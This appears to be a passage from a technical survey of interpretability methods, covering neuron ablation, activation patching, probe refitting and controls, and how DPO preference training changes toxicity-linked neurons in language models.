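A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activation and the partner's, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. If the neuron's activation is 3 and the partner's is 1, zeroing the neuron is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. If they are 3 and 2.8, zeroing is a dose of −29. Zeroing can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another, and the experimenter doesn't choose which.

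### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if removing the group substantially changes the prediction. It is sufficient if keeping the group and removing the others preserves it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q after the intervention:

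KL(p, q) = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

This is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ. In their test, removing a necessary group must give at least 0.7. Keeping only a sufficient group, along with a few neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, must give at most 0.2. They apply both tests within a chosen set of layers and also require that removing nearly all feed-forward neurons in those layers gives at least 0.7. Without this last condition, any group would count as sufficient on prompts where those layers hardly affect the prediction.

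After "an", one group of six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing these neurons changes the model's top word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The group was tested on 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all feed-forward neurons except four generally important ones | 3.15 |
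| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. The six selected neurons are therefore necessary and sufficient on most of these prompts, but only within their layers, because attention and the other 26 feed-forward layers ran as usual. Removing only the selected six did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in those layers, presumably because the neurons that remained favoured other words.

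Patching can test whether activations are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends testing necessity by putting activations from an altered text into the run on the original text. To test sufficiency, it recommends putting the original activations into the run on the altered text and checking whether they restore the behaviour. In its worked example, a neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" as inputs, and "Nobel" reaches it through an attention head. Testing necessity identifies the head, both words and the neuron. Testing sufficiency identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing.

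Even when restoring one component recovers the prediction, restoring others might have worked equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes the common inference from "patching this changes the behaviour" to "this is the mechanism". The same limit applies to increasing a neuron's activation, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues did with the "safe" and "thank" neurons in GPT-2.

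### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the total effect of an intervention as the change in the output when everything after it responds normally, and the direct effect as the change when every other component keeps its value from the original run. Zeroing a neuron while holding the normalization fixed has a direct effect of −mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ) on token t's score, up to a constant scale. Replacing eₜ with the probe direction gives the negative of the neuron's probe contribution.

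The selection scores discussed so far therefore concern direct effects, except those that take a gradient through later layers. Subtracting a vector from the last hidden state also tests only a direct effect, since no layers follow. An early neuron can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if later layers use its output.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a component directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Changes in later components have then made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and measure it as

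self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

### How a driver can look inert

Neurons that have the same function can each seem unnecessary. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the six "an" neurons had passed their tests. They kept only these six neurons and the generally important ones in the six layers, then removed each possible subset of the six.

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
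|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any single one | 0.06–0.07 |
| 11888 in layer 14 and 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| The same two and 14182 in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Testing these neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

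When neurons are redundant, the result also depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose two neurons each add 1 point to the lead of the model's answer, but each subtracts 2 on a contrasting text. Zeroing one neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same. Replacing one neuron's value with its value from the contrasting text (patching) makes the lead 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does, even though no part of the model compensates for an intervention.

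Later layers often compensate for changes to earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost token score. Another attention layer contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's score lowered it less. These figures are for whole layers, and changing a single neuron may trigger a much smaller response.

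Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads and also found compensation in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalization, since removing a component usually shortens the hidden state, and normalizing the shorter state enlarges the remaining differences between token scores. Some of the rest comes from a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single one of that layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect.

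Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components oppose the signal all the time, rather than starting to work when something breaks, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the activation of one layer-18 neuron with its value on the opposite statement cut the model's preference for the correct verdict, "true" or "false", by 53%. In three other models, two neurons together accounted for 54% to 57% of this preference.

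The team then looked at other neurons and attention directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They measured how much each one contributed to the verdict at different doses λ of the main neurons' signal, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the component works against the signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 had a clearly negative γ, 16 had a clearly positive one, and 13 showed no clear relation. The researchers had chosen all of them for the words they write, much as selection by value vector does, but most worked against the neurons that carry the answer. The study covers a single task, and the proportion may differ for other concepts. Still, a neuron can evidently write a concept's vocabulary without supporting the corresponding prediction.

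One way to find hidden backups is to remove the main components first, then test the others again. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this with attention heads in GPT-2 small. Removing three heads that copy a name reduced the name's lead by only 0.28 points out of 2.57. They rank every other head by how much more its removal matters once those three are gone. They also prove that activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model can't always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. One could test neurons the same way, by removing the top candidates and measuring how much more removing the next ones matters.

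### How a non-driver can look causal

An intervention that damages the whole model will usually also change the behaviour being studied. If zeroing some neurons makes GPT-2 produce garbled text, the text will contain fewer coherent insults, so its toxicity score may fall even if the neurons have nothing to do with toxicity. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of critical neurons can cripple a model's language ability, while masking 1,000 random neurons in one part of the feed-forward layers causes only moderate changes. A selected group that happens to include a critical neuron would therefore have a larger effect than random neurons, even if the group has no specific role in the behaviour.

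Interventions can also activate parts of the model that are inactive on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it sometimes makes the results misleading.

For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Later layers read only the second, which is always 0 on real text. Patching the component along (1, 1) from a run with the concept, (1, 0), into a run without it, (0, 0), changes the state to (0.5, 0.5). The output then changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The direction (1, 1) therefore appears to be the one the model uses, although the model's output doesn't depend on it in normal operation.

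Researchers disagree about how often such dormant pathways mislead in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds to a pretrained model pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so researchers can check whether a proposed warning sign detects the misleading interventions. Patching a single neuron with its activation from a real run reduces the risk because the neuron takes that value on some text, but the value may never occur alongside the other neurons' activations in the current run.

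### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Instead of subtracting a fixed vector, one can remove whatever lies along the probe direction ŵ:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The original probe then gives every text the same score. Researchers often conclude that the model needed the concept if its accuracy drops, and that it did not need the concept if its accuracy stays about the same. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the altered hidden states to check whether the concept was gone.

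The main experiments used transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, each with four layers and 128 hidden dimensions. The models tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After the ablation, the new probe's accuracy recovered to within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained models. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation, and in a recurrent network trained to detect an odd number of ones, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

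Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same value y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model's predictions depend on y, because y is still in the second coordinate.

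In the next experiment, Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and continued until no probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. For odd and even strings and permutations, removing one direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the probed information look irrelevant. Repeated removal, however, eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%.

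The exception was a recurrent network called Mamba on odd and even strings, where the loss averaged 46% but varied widely between training runs. In one run, a new probe performed close to chance after the removal of 23 directions, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

Removing random directions was a necessary control. On the bracket task, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions lowered the transformer's accuracy above chance by 93%, but removing as many random directions lowered it by 59%. The contrast was much clearer with only 32 directions, where the losses were 83% and 4%. In a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the loss from repeated removal on odd and even strings was 71%, compared with 2% for random directions. In the pretrained models, however, new probes could usually still read some of the information after 256 removals. The method also removes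 only what a linear probe can detect, and a model may store the same information in a nonlinear form.

Zeroing a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution, mᵢvᵢ, from the sum, whereas projection removes everything along a direction, whichever component wrote it. A neuron can contribute to a prediction even if other components also write the concept, so a new probe's success doesn't refute the claim that the neuron contributes. It does limit broader conclusions. If zeroing 128 toxicity neurons changes nothing, the model may still use toxicity information from elsewhere, and if the model becomes less toxic, those neurons may not be the only source of that information.

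One could adapt the repeated removal to neurons by zeroing the selected ones, training a new probe on the resulting hidden states, and selecting again. The number of zeroed neurons grows with each round, so each round needs its own comparison with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Controls

Random neurons are a fair comparison only if removing them disturbs the model about as much as removing the selected ones. Zeroing a neuron moves the hidden state by |mᵢ| |vᵢ|, so the comparison neurons should come from the same layers, in the same numbers, with similar value vector lengths and similar activations on the test prompts. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in how far it moved the output. A test of neurons should match the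 size of the disturbance but not the loss in performance, because that loss is the outcome being compared. If the selected neurons were no different from 100 matched groups, they would have about a 1% chance of having the largest effect.

The final test should use different prompts from those used to train the probe, choose the number of neurons or set the strength of the intervention. Shilov and colleagues found their groups on 10 million prompts and tested them on another 10 million. On 10.3% of these, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. A random baseline reached 3%, so passing the tests on a few prompts is not strong evidence by itself.

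Experiments also need a separate measure of general damage to the model, such as perplexity on ordinary text, and some prompts that don't involve the concept. If intervening on the selected neurons reduces insults more than intervening on the matched groups does, but raises perplexity no more, general damage is unlikely to explain the difference.

Another useful test is to change the activations in steps, for example to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their original values, and plot the effect. A neuron that normally drives the prediction should have an effect within its natural range, unless other neurons compensate. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at three doses and used them to predict the results at two intermediate doses. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond the partner's activation. An effect that appears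 only at activations that never occur on real text shows what the neuron can do under intervention.

A final control is to run the same intervention on an equal number of neurons selected another way, such as by activation or gradient. If these neurons change the output just as much, the probe-selected neurons may well matter, but the probe was not an especially good way to find them. The two lists can also overlap. Shilov and colleagues compared their gradient ranking with 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which an earlier study had selected by comparing output weights with directions trained on interventions. The top 40 neurons by gradient included 17 of the 28.

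## Toxicity before and after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues popularized probe-based neuron selection by using it to study toxic text. They wanted to know whether preference training removes the neurons that promote insults. Li and colleagues later extended the work to 17 languages. Yang and colleagues, with Lee as a co-author, extended it to larger models and concluded that the original explanation was incomplete.

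### Subtracting a selected direction

Lee, Bai and colleagues tested three directions: their toxicity probe, one of the 128 value vectors closest to it, and the main direction of those 128 vectors. They subtracted a multiple of one of these from GPT-2 medium's last hidden state as the model continued 1,199 prompts, which tests the direction rather than the neuron. The prompts came from the part of the public RealToxicityPrompts collection that provokes extremely toxic text, and the automated detector Perspective API scored the continuations. They chose the multiple so that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose about as much as it does after DPO. They repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B, which has gated layers.

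| | Toxicity, GPT-2 medium | Perplexity | Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| One value vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
| Main direction of the selected value vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.246 | 6.50 |
| Probe subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.138 | 6.59 |

The single value vector subtracted in GPT-2 belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19, the neuron closest to the probe. Without an intervention, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Holy" with a swear word. It continues with "Cow" when the vector is subtracted, and with "cow" after DPO.

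The most effective direction to subtract differed between the two models. In GPT-2, subtracting the probe lowered toxicity more than subtracting the value vector did. In Llama 2, subtracting the value vector lowered it by 0.188, and subtracting the probe lowered it by only 0.103. The value vector was chosen for its similarity to the probe, yet it worked better there, so a direction's closeness to the probe doesn't determine how strongly it affects the output. This may be because a probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise, whereas the model itself adds the value vector to the hidden state.

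The team also measured F1, the word overlap between the models' continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations. In GPT-2 the score barely changed. In Llama 2 it stayed at 0.225 under every subtraction but fell from 0.227 to 0.194 after DPO, so interventions that result in equal perplexity can still damage a model by different amounts. Subtracting a random vector, scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount, would be a useful control for general damage.

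### What DPO changed

For each pair of continuations that DPO learns from, let P be the probability of the preferred one under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected one. Training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β ln P − β ln N)

where σ is here the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant, 0.1 in this study. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the preferred continuation becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.63.

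Lee, Bai and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected continuations from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally. For the rejected ones, the team used PPLM, which shifts a model's activations during generation to raise a classifier's score, with the toxicity probe as the classifier. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs.

The rejected texts have the kind of toxicity that the probe detects, so a model that learns to avoid them will probably also move away from the probe direction. The training data therefore builds in some agreement between DPO and the probe-selected neurons. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used the same pairs for other models, where the connection is looser because each model has its own probe. Pairs written and ranked by people would make a cleaner test.

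After training, every set of weights in GPT-2 and Llama 2 still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors were still there, but in GPT-2 their neurons had become less active on the test prompts. Since the key vectors had hardly changed either, the hidden states they respond to must have. If DPO adds an offset δ to the hidden state, the input to neuron i's nonlinearity becomes

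kᵢ·(x + δ) = kᵢ·x + kᵢ·δ

If kᵢ·x is 1 and kᵢ·δ is −1.5, a GELU neuron's activation drops from 0.84 to −0.15. The team plotted hidden states at layer 19 before and after DPO and found that they had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region where neuron 770 is active.

The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors before layer 19 shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, but most of their neurons have slightly negative activations. The model therefore adds the changes with their signs reversed, which pushes the hidden state along the offset. GPT-2 medium has almost 78,000 neurons before layer 19, so each needs to contribute only a little. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because DPO penalizes departures from the original model.

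In Llama 2 they found no such pattern in the earlier value vectors. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two readings, and both fell for the top toxic neurons. When both readings fall, the activation falls by a larger proportion than either one. If both halve, the activation falls to a quarter.

Altering just seven of the selected neurons brought the toxicity of the fine-tuned GPT-2 back to its original level, so these neurons can still produce toxic text after DPO. The result doesn't establish that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, because an intervention can raise toxicity through a mechanism that training didn't change.

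### Seventeen languages

Li and colleagues found that DPO with English preference pairs also reduces toxicity in other languages. They generated 25 continuations with each of six models for each of about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages, and measured the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. After DPO, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT. For the other five models, it fell from between 45.6% and 64.2% to between 6.3% and 23.2%. The drop was smaller in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probably because the team trained under 2% of their weights.

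To explain the transfer, they examined the 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that had passed both their cosine ranking and their activity filter, each based on English text. Several of these neurons promote words with related meanings in many languages. Neuron 7176 in layer 13 promotes "sex" along with words for "girl" and "woman" in English, Dutch, Swedish and Russian. Another promotes "criticism", "politician" and "Obama". Such words are not toxic in themselves but are presumably common in toxic comments, and neither the probe nor the activity filter removes neurons that promote them.

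The team then added the same number γ to the activations of all 36 neurons while the model generated text. With negative values of γ, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of only four neurons that promote sexual words made the model continue a harmless opening with explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

The 82% reduction from 36 neurons is large, but it depends on how the experiment changes them. Replacing mᵢ with mᵢ + γ adds γvᵢ to the hidden state at every token, whether or not the neuron was active. A large negative offset therefore gives inactive neurons values that GELU never produces, so they add negative multiples of their value vectors. This is closer to steering with 36 vectors than to switching off 36 neurons, and it shows that these directions can control toxicity in all the languages. The main results also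 report toxicity but not fluency, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

Before DPO, the 36 neurons had positive average activations in many of the languages, and after DPO they were less active in all of them. The same neurons appear to respond to toxic prompts regardless of language, which would explain why English preference pairs are enough to reduce toxicity in the other languages.

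However, neurons chosen for high activations may become less active after almost any retraining. Yang and colleagues found that neurons with higher activations before DPO tended to have larger drops, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.35 in four models, and attributed this to regression to the mean. A fair comparison would therefore include neurons that were equally active before DPO but whose value vectors are unrelated to toxicity.

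If a Spanish sentence and its English translation produce similar hidden states, they should activate the same key vectors, and English training should transfer well to Spanish. Li and colleagues also measured this similarity using 200 translated prompts, scoring each language by how often a sentence's hidden state was closest to that of its English counterpart. Languages with higher scores showed larger reductions in toxicity after DPO, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were among the languages that improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. High-scoring languages also tend to be close relatives of English, and the lowest-scoring ones had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the correlation doesn't show that the toxic neurons are the cause.

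### How much of DPO's effect the selected neurons carry

In the original account of GPT-2, DPO shifts the hidden state, which makes the toxic neurons less active. Yang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement this reduced activity explains. They trained a probe for each of four models, with accuracies between 91% and 96%, and selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it. They then ran each pre-DPO model with these neurons set to their average post-DPO activations, changing nothing else.

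If T stands for the average toxicity score, the share of DPO's effect that the patched neurons reproduce is

share = (T(original) − T(patched)) / (T(original) − T(after DPO))

For GPT-2 medium this gives (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 23.9%. These scores come from a different detector, Detoxify, and are not comparable with those of the earlier study. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere.

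The team patched activations to match their average after DPO, but it is unclear whether they set each activation to that average or shifted it by the average difference. If they set it to a constant, the neuron also loses all its variation from token to token, and part of the measured effect comes from that loss instead of from DPO. In later experiments, the team patched more than half of all neurons, and perplexity hardly changed. Freezing that many neurons would normally raise perplexity sharply, so the team may have shifted the activations instead. Patching the neurons with their own average from before DPO would resolve this, since it should have no effect if only the shift matters.

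*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier workshop version of the study, attributes 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons that became less active. That figure comes from projecting activations onto the probe, so it measures a share of the movement along the probe, not of the drop in toxicity.

The low shares are consistent with the finding that DPO adds an offset to the hidden state. The offset can make later toxic neurons less active, an effect that Lee, Bai and colleagues emphasize. It also remains in the running sum up to the last layer, where it changes the token scores directly. If most of the improvement comes from this direct change, the top neurons account for little of it even though they become less active.

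### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron in each model. Let Δᵢ be a neuron's probe contribution before DPO minus its contribution after, so a positive Δᵢ means the neuron adds less to the probe's score after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model had a positive Δᵢ, and the rest changed in the opposite direction. The average activation changed by between 0.7% (Llama) and 16.7% (Mistral). DPO's net effect along the probe is thus the small difference between two large, opposite totals.

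The team divided the neurons with a positive Δᵢ into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from the probe and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative.

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect on the probe's score before DPO | What DPO did | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the probe | Positive | Raises it | Lowered the activation | 6.9% | 25.4% |
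| Towards the probe | Negative | Lowers it | Lowered the activation further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from the probe | Positive | Lowers it | Raised the activation further | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from the probe | Negative | Raises it | Raised the activation | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The original explanation covers only neurons like those in the top row. Half of the GPT-2 neurons in question are in the bottom row, and a ranking by cosine similarity puts them last.

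In the column on what DPO did, neurons that point towards toxicity became less active and neurons that point away from it became more active. This pattern follows from how the groups are defined. The value vectors barely changed, so Δᵢ is approximately (mᵢ(before) − mᵢ(after)) (vᵢ·ŵ), where ŵ is the probe scaled to length 1. When this product is positive, the activation must have fallen if vᵢ·ŵ is positive and risen if it is negative. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random, since they hardly correlate with cosine similarity to the probe.

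Patching the groups gives independent evidence, because it measures toxicity in the generated text. The team patched one group after another into the original model. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores as shares of DPO's reduction.

| Intervention in the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons closest to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
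| Towards the probe, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also away from the probe, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also towards the probe, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Probe subtracted from the last hidden state | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |

(The figures for Mistral use the toxicity score after DPO in the main results, 0.191. An appendix gives 0.221, which would raise Mistral's shares by about a tenth.)

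Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. Perplexity stayed nearly the same, but F1 dropped from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 and proportionally less in the other models. In every model, patching all four groups worked at least as well as subtracting the probe, and far better than patching the 256 selected neurons. Changing feed-forward activations is therefore enough to reduce toxicity by this much.

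This doesn't mean that DPO works only through these four groups. The team chose neurons by how their contributions changed after DPO, and left out all those whose contribution had increased. Suppose the decreases in a model add up to 10 and the increases to 8. DPO then lowers the probe's score by 2, whereas patching only the decreases lowers it by 10, before later layers respond. The patched model would then be expected to be much less toxic than the fine-tuned one, but it was only slightly less toxic in two cases and slightly more toxic in the other two. Movement along the probe is evidently a rough guide to toxicity in the text. Patching all feed-forward neurons, including those whose contribution increased, would better test how much of DPO's effect they account for.

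As a check, the team also patched the neurons whose contribution had increased. Toxicity rose in all four models, as expected. In GPT-2 it reached 0.853, but log perplexity rose from 3.08 to 6.05, so perplexity went from about 22 to over 400. At that level the model hardly produces normal text, which makes its toxicity score hard to interpret. The rises in Gemma (0.488 to 0.686) and Mistral (0.507 to 0.611) are more convincing because perplexity barely changed.

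The share of DPO's effect that each group of neurons reproduces also depends on what else is patched. In Mistral, patching the roughly 71,000 neurons that point towards the probe and had positive activations reproduced 2% of the effect, while patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduced 16%. If effects simply added up, the 71,000 neurons should have done more, since they all moved away from toxicity. The rise from 41% to 98% in GPT-2 therefore doesn't measure the second group alone, because patching in another order might divide the total differently.

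### Carrying DPO's effect and causing toxicity

The patching measures how much of DPO's effect passes through the 256 selected neurons, so the low shares don't show that these neurons contribute little to toxic text in the original model. Measuring that contribution requires removing the neurons entirely and seeing what changes.

If DPO lowers a neuron's activation just before an insult from 1.5 to 1.4, patching changes the neuron's output by 0.1vᵢ, while zeroing it would change the output by 1.5vᵢ, fifteen times as much. A neuron whose activation DPO did not change would have a share of zero, even if the model could not produce insults without it. This matters most in Llama, where DPO changed activations by an average of only 0.7%. Patching 256 neurons by such small amounts would probably have little effect, however important the neurons were.

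| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Give the selected neurons their activations from after DPO, in the original model | How much of DPO's improvement these changes can produce alone |
| Give them their original activations, in the fine-tuned model | How much of DPO's improvement depends on these changes |
| Set them to zero or to a neutral average, in the original model | How much they contribute to toxicity before DPO |

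Yang and colleagues report the experiment in the top row. The bottom row is the relevant one for selection with a probe, because the method is supposed to find neurons that drive toxic predictions, not neurons that a particular fine-tuning procedure changes. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports that ablating the most toxic neurons was not enough to match DPO. That limits their role, but they could still cause a good part of the toxicity, since matching DPO is a demanding test. A comparison with matched random neurons would settle whether they do.

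How much the neurons contribute by themselves remains open, and the large effects of subtraction don't settle it. Subtracting one value vector achieved 60% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and 85% in Llama 2, far more than patching 256 neurons did in the later study. But the experimenter chooses the size of a subtraction, and can make it much larger than any change the neuron or DPO produces. Together, the two studies are consistent with the idea that the selected vectors can be used to control toxicity effectively, and that DPO mostly leaves them untouched.

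### Editing half of all neurons

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's effect without fine-tuning. They grouped all neurons by alignment with the probe and by the sign of the activation, this time without using any information from after DPO. In each group, they changed the activations of a fraction of the neurons by 1% in the direction that lowers the probe's score. When they edited 55% of the neurons, starting with those of highest cosine similarity, toxicity was at least as low as after DPO in all four models.

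| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 1% edit, 55% of neurons, chosen by cosine | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| 1% edit, 55% of neurons, chosen by small activation | 0.111 | 0.258 | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| 5% edit, 50% of neurons, chosen by cosine | 0.211 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.264 |

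Perplexity hardly changed with the 55% edit chosen by cosine. However, the gain came with a lower F1 in every model, most clearly in Llama, where it fell from 0.225 to 0.196.

A change of 1% sounds too small to matter, but here all the changes point the same way. If α is the relative size of the edit, the direct effect on the probe's score is

change in score = −α Σᵢ |mᵢ(w·vᵢ)|

summed over the edited neurons. Suppose every neuron in GPT-2 medium has a contribution of the same size c. Editing 55% of them by 1% lowers the score by about 541c, as much as removing 541 neurons that all raise it. Before the edit, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If their signs were random, the total over all 98,304 neurons would typically be only about 314c. Many tiny edits can therefore outweigh the complete removal of 256 neurons.

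The success of this method may not be evidence for ranking neurons by cosine similarity, since toxicity also fell sharply in all four models when the team instead chose the neurons with the smallest activations. This alternative did better than the cosine ranking in GPT-2, slightly worse in Llama, and clearly worse in Gemma and Mistral. Yang and colleagues call it slightly less effective overall. It still used the probe to decide whether to raise or lower each activation. The direction of these changes may thus matter more than the choice of neurons, at least when the edit covers half of the model.

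Two results don't fit a simple sum of neuron contributions. Neurons with small activations contribute little, so a 1% edit to them should change the score much less, but in GPT-2 it lowered toxicity more. An edit five times as large, applied to only slightly fewer neurons, should have had a much stronger effect, but its effect was weaker in all four models. Responses in later layers and details of how the team applied the edits may partly explain these results. Until someone explains them, the method's success is weak evidence for any account of how individual neurons contribute to toxicity.

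The probe determines both which neurons are edited and in which directions, and two further runs would separate these roles. One would edit randomly chosen neurons in the directions the probe prescribes. The other would edit the neurons with the highest cosines, but in random directions. If only the second run loses the effect, the probe is useful here as a direction for steering the whole model, and the ranking of neurons adds little.

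## Self-verification, space and time

The toxicity studies had no known cause to compare with the selected neurons, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a model cause it to write an insult. Lee, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a task that the model can't solve without attention. Their probes led them to neurons that output the result of the model's check on its own arithmetic, but that result depended mostly on attention heads in earlier layers.

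### A model that marks its own attempts

The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, one can combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28, since 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. An early write-up of the project, *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), includes a sample from early in training, in which the model reasons in loose prose. After enough training, it always lists its attempts in the same way and ends each one with "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)".

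The target is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by comparing the result with that earlier token. Feed-forward layers can't make this comparison alone because they process each position separately. Information from earlier tokens reaches the current position through attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Each head adds a transformed, weighted average of those tokens' hidden states to the current one. Some of the verification therefore has to happen in attention heads, whichever neurons a probe selects.

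The probe's exact position matters because a probe at the opening bracket can succeed in late layers just by detecting the next word, which is "this" or "not". The probe in the early write-up takes the hidden state at that bracket, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the fourth layer on. Lee, Sun and colleagues describe a position one token earlier, where the next token is the bracket itself. However, the tokens they list as closest to their probe match the early write-up's list for layer 35, even including fragments such as "quis" and "esac". So at least that probe probably uses the hidden state at the bracket, and its direction may largely represent the difference between "this" and "not" as the next word.

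Adding the "solution found" direction to the hidden state changes the model's verdict. In one example, the target was 46 and the model had calculated 52. With the direction added in layers 24 to 36, it continued "Yes, we got it!" and gave the wrong equation as its answer. In another example, it wrote "Indeed", then noticed the mistake and went on searching. When the experimenter added the direction at every step, the model repeated "Yes! It works!". According to the early write-up, the probe is probably a mix of synonyms for "correct" and "incorrect", and steering with it makes such words more likely. These are single examples, and they don't show how the model reaches its verdict without steering.

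### Silencing the neurons

The team used the probes to identify 50 success neurons per layer, whose value vectors point towards "solution found", and 50 failure neurons, whose value vectors point towards "no solution". One success neuron in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", and one in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and "accurately". Several failure neurons promote Chinese words for "failed" or "lack".

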